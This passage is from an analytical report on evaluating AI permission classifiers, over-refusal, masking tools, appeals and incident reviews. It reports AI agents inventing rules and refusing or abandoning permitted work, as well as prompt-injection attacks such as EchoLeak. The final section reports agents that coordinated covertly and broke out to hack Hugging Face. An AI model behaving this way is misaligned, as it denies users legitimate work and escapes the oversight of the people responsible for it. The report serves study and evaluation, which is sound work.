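The 17% is also imprecise because the set is so small. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, or 17.3%. A standard way to find the range of plausible true rates is to keep every rate p for which the observed 17.3% lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/52). The two ends of the range are:

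- p = 9.4%: standard error 4.0 points, and 9.4 + 1.96 × 4.0 ≈ 17.3
- p = 29.7%: standard error 6.3 points, and 29.7 − 1.96 × 6.3 ≈ 17.3

The classifier could therefore miss between about 9% and 30% of overreaching actions like these. The count of 9 is also approximate, because Anthropic may have averaged several runs. A single pass over 52 cases couldn't produce the first check's 6.6%, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%.

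Anthropic used the same overreaching cases to tune the first check and to compare designs. A system chosen for doing well on particular cases tends to do somewhat worse on new ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test that handled this problem better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic some attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

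Repeating cases can make a test look larger than it is. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material that the agent read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is very probably below about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each attack usually come out the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 4%. The test also provides little evidence that the classifier helped, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without permission checks.

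The cause of a miss can indicate whether the approval was reasonable. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had the user's exact words when it approved these actions, so a lack of information does little to justify the approvals.

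### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. When Claude Code asks users for permission, they approve 97% of the prompts. Most of the approved commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands people would catch.

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment testing whether people would approve a dangerous command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

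The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

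With over a thousand cases, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, so the study's design is a bigger source of doubt. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and someone guarding a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user consented. Because every scored command was dangerous, the experiment doesn't measure how often the testers or the classifier block harmless ones. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result to support making it the default, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

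Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for Claude Code as a whole.

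### How another test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 requests that stated a clear purpose but left the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk vague. The requests covered four routine jobs, such as restarting a service or cancelling a computing job. Claude Code carried out the requests in auto mode, taking 253 actions that changed something.

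Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that auto mode stopped 27 unauthorised actions and let 115 through, while it blocked 22 authorised actions and allowed 89. The miss rate is therefore 115/142, or 81.0%. A Claude Opus model judged which actions the request had authorised, and people checked its judgements.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from what counts as a decision. Auto mode allows some kinds of action automatically, so it never sent 93 of the 253 actions to the classifier. Among the 160 that the classifier did examine, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked, or 70.3%. The miss rate across all 253 actions is higher and is the relevant one for a user, who is exposed to every action, but the 70.3% is fairer to the classifier, which can't block actions it never receives.

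The remaining gap comes from the cases and their labels. Anthropic's set of 52 included only actions that somebody had objected to. Ji and colleagues counted any action outside what the request authorised, and half of their requests concerned low-risk development systems, where a real user might not have minded. Stricter labels would raise the miss rate, but they should also turn some wrongful blocks into correct ones. Yet auto mode blocked 19.8% of authorised actions in Ji and colleagues' test, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's. Their cases were therefore probably harder to tell apart as well, which was the purpose of the benchmark.

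Some of those wrongful blocks may have been reasonable. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones, and greater caution makes sense where a mistake would do more damage.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload and don't consider the two contradictory. The same classifier, or later versions of it, has produced very different miss rates:

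| Dangerous actions tested | Source of the label | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Written to be dangerous | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands shown to testers | Chosen as clearly dangerous | 11% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Someone refused or flagged them | 17% |
| 142 unauthorised actions after vague requests | A model's judgement, checked by people | 81% |

The classifier did best when the danger was in the command itself and worst when it depended on what the user had meant. The 81% figure comes from a version tested by April 2026, before Anthropic announced later improvements, so it may not describe the current version.

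### Refusing harmless requests

Developers have tested for years whether their chat models refuse harmless questions. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that in its own test Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and Opus 4 refused 0.05%. In July 2026, it described Opus 5's rate of such refusals as among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, concludes that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

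Rates are much higher in outside tests with harder questions. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. The makers of eight sets had labelled 5,914 of these prompts harmless, although many look dangerous. The table shows results for the leading model from each of three developers on four of the sets. "Blocked" means that a separate classifier stopped the prompt before or while Opus 5 answered.

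| Set of harmless prompts | Opus 5 refused | Opus 5 blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| PHTest | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 17.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 15.7% | 13.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

A developer could truthfully report that its model refuses under 1% of harmless prompts or more than a quarter of them, depending on the test set it uses. Current models make almost no mistakes on XSTest, an older set. FalseReject is newer and targets prompts that models would wrongly refuse. Neither set is a sample of what users normally ask.

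Opus 5's results depend heavily on whether the test includes the classifier. Over all eight sets, the classifier blocked 517 harmless prompts, and the published rates imply that the model itself refused about 320 more. Together they stopped about 14% of the harmless prompts, and the classifier was responsible for over 60% of those stopped. The user gets no answer either way, but a developer needs to know which part refused, because retraining the model won't fix a faulty classifier.

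The same distinction may explain why Opus 5.5 rarely refuses harmless requests in Anthropic's tests but often refuses requests in other people's. The system card acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity classifiers temporarily have a wider safety margin while Anthropic works on their false alarms. This margin affected *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate a computer environment, although it wasn't designed to test refusals. Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items, and nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused 41%, and the older Fable 5 refused 80%. The study tested 20 models, and all the provider refusals came from Claude models. Nobody had labelled the items as harmless for a refusal test, so the 41% isn't a wrongful refusal rate, but it does show that a user with an unusual task can have a large share of their requests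 refused.

Biology shows a similar pattern. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless research prompts 91.7% of the time, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the whole set, including its borderline prompts. The 91.7% is based on 12 prompts, each tried five times. If the repeats mostly agree, the evidence is closer to 11 refusals in 12 cases, and the true rate is plausibly between about 65% and 99%. Mistral's low rate isn't necessarily better, because a model that answers almost everything will also answer questions it should refuse. In Jordan's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, more than any other model, but it also refused the most prompts in all three harmful sets.

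Deciding whether a reply is a refusal also takes some judgement. Jordan used two models from other developers as judges and counted a reply as a refusal only if both classified it as one. Searching for typical opening phrases, a common shortcut, put GPT-5 mini's refusals at 32.8% of all prompts, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often apologises and then answers. For Opus 5, the shortcut gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%. Jordan also labelled 100 replies by hand, choosing mostly difficult ones. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of the 89. This comparison checks whether the model refused, but not whether the prompt was really harmless.

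A test can sometimes reveal a bad refusal even when the right answer is unknown. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one version of the task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The order of the options can't change how harmful the question is, so the system was inconsistent, whether or not it should have refused. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The safety filter gave no reason for the refusals, so the researchers couldn't investigate further.

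Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. In November, the company counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. The blocks weren't labeled as right or wrong, so the counts don't show how many of the eliminated blocks were mistakes.

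Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stricter safeguards, so sending the same labelled prompts to both would show how many harmless requests and how many harmful ones the extra safeguards stop.

Single-question tests also miss refusals that develop during long tasks. In *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an iXBT article, an Anthropic spokesperson says that Claude sometimes invents rules for itself during long work and follows them so strictly that it won't do things it is allowed to do. In tests of open research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and difficult sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.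 A test that scores only the first reply would count all these sessions as accepted requests.

The same article reports that for the first two days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing advanced language models without showing a warning, so users had no way of noticing. The company estimates that this affected about 0.03% of traffic and now calls it a mistake. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer has nothing obvious to appeal, but a tester who already has the correct answers could find the weakness by comparing the model's work on restricted and unrestricted subjects.

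### Names that the software leaves visible

Once people have marked every item that should be hidden in a set of documents, a tester can calculate the masking software's precision and recall. Precision is the share of hidden items that people had marked, and recall is the share of marked items that the software hid.

Suppose the gas supplier tests two tools on 1,000 engineers' notes containing 5,000 customer names, with these invented results:

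| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 4,950 | 4,990 |
| Names missed | 50 | 10 |
| Other words hidden needlessly | 550 | 1,663 |
| Precision | 90% | 75% |
| Recall | 99% | 99.8% |

Tool B misses 40 fewer names than Tool A but makes 1,113 more needless masks. It is therefore the better choice if a missed name does more than about 28 times as much harm as a needless mask. Tool A has the higher F1, a common score that combines precision and recall with equal weight, at 94% compared with 86% for Tool B.

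Missing a name could easily be worse than masking too much. An analyst who finds a street name hidden can ask for it back, but the supplier can't make a stranger forget a customer's name. One visible name can also undo the correct masks around it. If a note mentions the same customer five times and the tool hides four of those mentions, recall for that note is 80%, but the fifth mention still identifies the customer.

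A masking tool with 99% recall can leave customers identifiable in far more than 1% of documents. If each note mentions its customer five times and the tool misses each mention independently 1% of the time, about 4.9% of notes will reveal who the customer is. If the misses cluster in a few badly formatted notes, fewer customers are exposed. The supplier should count the people who remain identifiable as well as the words the tool hid.

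An average can also hide much lower recall for some groups. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 names are of a kind that was rare in Tool A's training data, and 40 of the tool's 50 misses are among them. Its recall is 80% for those names and 99.8% for the rest. Customers with unusual names would bear most of the risk, even though overall recall is 99%.

Needless masks can do serious harm. If the tool hides the house number in a report of a gas leak, the emergency crew may go to the wrong door. The right balance between precision and recall depends on who will read the document and why, so one target won't suit every release.

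### How common the cases are, and who set the standard

A labelled test measures how a system treats each kind of case, but not how often each kind occurs in use. Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions and misses 17% of overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 were overreaching, then in 10,000 actions it would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40, so 17% of its blocks would be right. If one action in 100 were overreaching, it would correctly block about 83 and still wrongly block about 40, so 68% of its blocks would be right. A reviewer who examined only the blocks might call the same classifier careless in the first case and good in the second.

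The value of the second check depends on the same unknown. In both situations, it prevents about 800 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but it misses about one more overreach in the first and ten more in the second. By the threshold introduced earlier, the second check is worthwhile in the first situation unless a miss does nearly 800 times as much harm as a needless block, and in the second unless it does about 77 times as much. A needless block usually leads to one retry, while a miss might delete a database, so the same design could be reasonable in one company and not in another.

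The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of dangerous cases. If a quarter of real overreaches resembled those in the study by Ji and colleagues and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the miss rate would be about 33%. An organisation can estimate its own mix by labelling a random sample of actions large enough to include some overreaches.

Labels can also be wrong, and small labelling errors matter most when the rate being measured is tiny. Auto mode blocked about 40 of the 10,000 actions that Anthropic treated as harmless. If 20 of those 40 were real overreaches, the true wrongful block rate would be about half the published one.

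Sometimes the label comes from another AI system. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude, when assessing its own conversations, found 78% of those that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. This measures agreement between the two systems, so a kind of fraud that both overlook doesn't change the score, and a fraud that only Claude finds can count as a false alarm.

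Human labellers can all miss the same thing too. If the supplier tells its staff to mark only names, a note about "the dentist at the end of Mill Lane" counts as fully masked, although every neighbour knows who it is. If another labeller marked the occupation and the street, the same software's measured recall would fall.

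## Experiments on who appeals and how reviewers judge

In the earlier example, System A's overturn rate could have been high because its appeal process discouraged people with weak cases. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of friction on real appeals with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a Reddit photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. The moderators can ban people permanently and often use automated tools to enforce their rules.

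### Who finishes an appeal

Between April and August 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned 438 of them to the usual process, in which moderators see the appeal as soon as the user replies to the ban message. A bot sent the other 442 a link to a form and hid each user's messages from the moderators until that user had completed it. The form asked users to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the rule in their own words, explain what they had done and why, say how they might behave in future, and pick which of five sample comments the community should allow. The users didn't know they were in an experiment.

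Those who finished typically took about five minutes, but 70% never did.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of those submitted | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Granted, as a share of those seen | 11.0% | 32.1% |

A five-minute form therefore tripled the success rate of the appeals that moderators reviewed. The bans should have been equally sound in both groups, because the form was assigned at random. Someone who saw only the last row might have concluded that the moderators were making three times as many mistakes.

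The form filtered out weak appeals more than strong ones. Atreja and colleagues trained a simple model on 6,543 older appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal. The odds of completing the form rose by about 40% for each ten-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of success. Of the people whose first message was abusive, 8.7% completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the rest.

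But of the 311 people who gave up, 259 had written a first message that the researchers' software did not flag as toxic. Atreja and colleagues describe those who gave up as insincere or toxic, but they didn't measure sincerity directly. They also acknowledge that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder.

The form may have kept some people from winning appeals they deserved to win, even though the numbers of granted appeals were similar. Chance could easily explain the difference between 48 and 42 (p = 0.55), but so few successes leave a wide margin of error. The form could have lowered the share of appellants who succeeded by as much as 5.5 percentage points, which is half of all successes, or raised it by 2.5. It also gave moderators information they found useful, so some people with good cases may have given up while others won because they explained themselves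 better, leaving the total about the same. The researchers could have separated these effects by having moderators also judge the abandoned appeals.

A granted appeal didn't necessarily mean the ban had been a mistake. Moderators said they were more likely to unban people who apologised and understood the rules, although they sometimes found they had banned someone after missing a joke. In an earlier pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, so the researchers added the question asking people to copy out the reason.

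If the gas supplier introduces a form like this, it should publish how many customers start an appeal as well as how many finish one. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a rise in its overturn rate came from worse refusals or a longer form.

### Judging a decision after learning how it ended

Knowing what happened after a decision can distort a reviewer's judgement of an appeal or incident in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once she knows that it happened. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because the result was bad, even if she knows the odds.

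The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. The web article *Hindsight bias* describes one test in which five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups were each told that a different ending had happened, and the fifth was told nothing. The students then said how likely they would have thought each of the four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. They tended to give a higher probability to the ending they believed had happened.

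Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures, one of them from 2025, and one success. In the successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues found the bias among 890 people. They also repeated a related experiment from 1977, this time with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the average effect as 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the result rates its likelihood higher than about two-thirds of people who don't know it. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so the two failures don't refute it, but they are a reason not to assume that it affects every reviewer equally.

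The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's first experiment, published in 1988, had only 20 participants, who each rated 15 medical decisions, some identical except for their outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people, who each saw only one version of one case.

The patient was a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. If the extra five years apply to those who survive the operation, he would live an average of 13.8 more years with it (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it. The decision was therefore defensible before anyone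 knew the result.

Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct):

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Participants had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before rating the decision, yet they still rated the same decision much lower when it ended badly. They also judged the physician more harshly than the patient after a failure, but not after a success. If this is because the physician was risking someone else's life, people may also judge an assistant more harshly when it releases other people's records, although nobody tested that here.

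Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and even they gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Most of the others thought it should count, so many reviewers may not agree with the standard that courts apply to police officers.

The experiment is a limited guide to incident reviews because its participants were online volunteers rather than trained reviewers, and they read a single medical story. Aiyer and colleagues also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so they can't say whether failure lowered the ratings, success raised them, or both.

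### The same approval after harm and after none

Suppose the gas supplier's assistant approves a request from a new e-mail address and a phone number already on file. In the earlier example, only 0.1% of such requests came from impostors, and the average loss was 1 unit from approving a request and 5 from refusing it. In one version of the file, the requester was a thief who used the record to open a credit account in the customer's name, and in the other, the requester was the customer and nothing happened.

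The assistant had the same information both times, so a reviewer should reach the same verdict on whether the approval was reasonable. With the first file, hindsight bias might lead her to say the new e-mail address was an obvious warning, although the 999 harmless requests in every 1,000 had one too. Even if she accepts that impostors were this rare, outcome bias might lead her to call the approval careless. If the supplier responds by refusing all such requests, it will lose five times as much on average.

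This also makes it risky to compare scores from incident reviews with scores from random audits. Reviewers will tend to rate the approvals in incident files lower, even if they were no worse than those in the audit. Reviewers may also disagree more about the approvals in incident files. In the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, ratings of the physician's decision were nearly twice as spread out after failure as after success.

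The same bias can affect how reviewers judge refusals. Accounting researchers have found that supervisors may mark an auditor down for the cost of extra checks that find nothing wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a refused customer was genuine may fault a refusal that was sensible at the time. Under the supplier's original policy, 98% of the people it refused were genuine, so almost every refusal would look bad in hindsight. Appeals could therefore push the supplier towards approving too much, while incident reviews push it towards refusing too much.

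### When reviewers start from someone else's decision

A reviewer who can see the original decision may go along with it. A review programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, shows how little such a second look can achieve. From 2003 to 2016, the Board randomly picked 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions for a team of attorneys to check. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft.

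The drafts that got the extra check were chosen at random, so the others provide a fair comparison. If the reviews had worked, courts should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts sent decisions back. David Ames, a co-author, used to run the review office and knew the programme from the inside, but he had also come to doubt it.

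The Board nevertheless told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, courts sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Appealed decisions are unrepresentative, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the decisions passed were faulty. But differences in who chose to appeal can't explain why the reviewed drafts did no better than the unreviewed ones.

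Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues think the programme probably failed by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy figure that the Board reported. The reviewers counted errors very leniently. If 91–95% of drafts passed, they found errors in 5–9%. If those drafts were as likely as others to be appealed, correcting all of them successfully would have reduced the share of appealed decisions sent back by at most nine percentage points. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to give Congress an appearance of accuracy.

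The problem continued after the study. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that a court had sent back about 80% of appealed Board decisions over three fiscal years, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. A veteran whose case goes back for this reason may still not be entitled to benefits. GAO couldn't verify the Board's accuracy figures for two of the four years it examined because the Board had lost data. In December 2024, the Board adopted a procedure that gives judges ten days to say whether they will correct an error that reviewers find.

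The Board's experience is consistent with reviewers deferring to the draft in front of them, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the study didn't compare reviewers who saw the draft with reviewers who saw only the evidence. It compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. The reviewers' standard was so lenient that they might have passed most drafts even if seeing the judge's conclusion didn't influence them.

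### How far reviewers disagree

Whether a decision survives can also depend on who reviews it. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) gives an example of two judges in the same US disability benefits office, one of whom granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. They decided different cases, but the claimants came from the same population. Assuming cases were assigned at random, the two judges would have disagreed on at least 70% of them if both had decided every case. The gap between these two judges is unusually large.

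Such a gap doesn't show which judge was wrong, or whether the rule was so vague that both readings were defensible. GAO recommended that the Board of Veterans' Appeals study how consistent its judges are. The Board objected that such a study could threaten the judges' independence, and the recommendation was still open in March 2025.

Jordan's two AI judges sometimes disagreed even about whether a chat model had refused at all. Whether a refusal was reasonable is harder to judge, because that also depends on the stakes and the alternatives.

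An organisation that measures agreement should allow for chance. Suppose two reviewers each uphold 90% of refusals and agree on 88% of cases. If they had picked their answers at random at those rates, they would both uphold 81% and both reverse 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

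They covered only a third of it, so 88% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds.

### A blind review procedure

These findings suggest a procedure for the gas supplier. An employee who won't take part in the review prepares each file, and then:

1. The employee includes only what the assistant had when it made the decision, such as the request, the rule in force and the results of any identity checks. A separate list shows what the supplier knew but hadn't made available to the assistant, so that reviewers can judge the supplier on it.
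2. The employee removes the outcome and the assistant's decision. The reviewers say what they would have decided, and which other decisions they would also have considered reasonable.
3. Two reviewers work separately, and the supplier records both answers before they discuss the case. A third reviewer settles any disagreement that remains.
4. The reviewers then see any new evidence and answer again, and the supplier records whether it changed their minds.

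The woman who was refused a record sent a copy of her passport with her appeal. If both reviewers would have refused her on the original file but released the record after seeing the passport, the refusal was wrong but reasonable. If neither reviewer thinks refusing was reasonable even without the passport, her complaint was justified from the start.

Removing the outcome from the file doesn't help if reviewers can guess it. When every file comes from an incident, they know something went wrong, and when every file comes from an appeal against a refusal, they know what the assistant decided. The supplier can avoid this by mixing the cases, for example by combining 10 approvals that led to harm with 40 similar ones that didn't and some refusals. If the reviewers criticise 4 of the 10 harmful approvals and 16 of the 40 harmless ones, they have found the same rate of bad decisions in both groups.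 The supplier then has a problem with its approvals in general, which it would have missed by studying only the 10 incidents.

For masking, reviewers can mark what they would hide in the original document, and the supplier can compare their marks with the software's. The reviewers see the private details when they do this, so the supplier has to restrict who does the reviews.

Most of the procedure is reasoned from the experiments rather than tested by them:

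| Step | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| Restrict the file to what the system had | None of them compared restricted files with full ones |
| Hide the outcome | Different outcomes changed ratings, but Aiyer and colleagues had no group that didn't know the outcome |
| Hide the first decision | The Board's reviewers worked from drafts, and nobody compared them with reviewers who didn't |
| Use two independent reviewers | The two benefits judges show why one reviewer may not be enough, but not how much a second would help |
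| Record new evidence separately | The Reddit form added information, but moderators didn't decide each case with and without it |

Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested their similar proposal for re-judging granted appeals either.

Sometimes the outcome can't be hidden from reviewers, such as when a death has been in the news. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found people showed less outcome bias if they first had to think about the decision-maker's intentions. For an assistant that has no clear intentions, the nearest equivalent may be having reviewers write down what information it had and the risks of each option before they rate its decision. That version is also untested.

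The supplier could run its own test of hiding outcomes by giving reviewers the same files and randomly choosing which reviewers see the outcome. If knowing about the harm reduced the share of approvals that reviewers called reasonable from 90% to 75%, a test with about 100 reviews in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including some files for which experts had already agreed on the correct answer would also show which group judged more accurately.

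## Incident retrospectives and what they found

Incident reviewers can rarely use the blind procedure in full, because they already know that something went wrong. They can still limit hindsight bias by working in a fixed order.

Suppose a gas supplier's automated assistant sends a customer's record to a stranger on a Thursday. The reviewers first build a timeline. On Monday an engineer switched off the identity check to repair it. On Tuesday a monitoring tool reported an unusual number of requests for records, and the duty manager read the report but left the assistant running.

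The reviewers then mark the decision points, the moments when someone, or the software, could have acted differently. For each one, they write down what the decider knew, the alternatives and their drawbacks before discussing whether the decision was reasonable. The manager knew about the surge in requests but not about the identity check, and the engineer knew about the check but not about the surge. Last, the reviewers look for contributing factors, the conditions that made a bad decision more likely or more harmful. One is that nobody had to tell the manager when a check was off. Reviewers who go straight to causes can easily settle on whoever acted last, which here was the assistant.

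Many software companies make these reviews blameless, meaning that they agree beforehand not to use the findings to punish anyone. Only the manager knows why he left the assistant running, and he will say less if he could lose his job over the answer. US law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on transport accidents out of lawsuits for damages. A blameless review can still conclude that a decision was unreasonable, but it leaves a court or a disciplinary hearing to decide who should be punished or pay damages.

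### System, context and cognition

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this kind of review to AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. They sort contributing factors into three classes:

- System factors are in place before the agent starts a task. They include its training data, the way it learned, the developer's standing instructions, and the software connecting the model to its tools.
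- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent does with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other two. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour, without assuming that a model has a human-like mind.

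Ezell and colleagues try their scheme, which covers system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, on EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was that Copilot's filters didn't stop the instructions going in or the data coming out, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as suspicious and followed it anyway. The public advisories don't show which happened, and Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the model's reasoning trace and the logs to find out.

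### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators had reasoning traces for the best-documented incident so far. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, except that the agents could download software through a shared package server.

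The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages on the package server and later use it to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert about other suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
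| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic. Staff discover the administrator access, rebuild the server and close the flaw. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
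| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the break-in. |

The alert on 19 July was triggered by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without their attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the break-in.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

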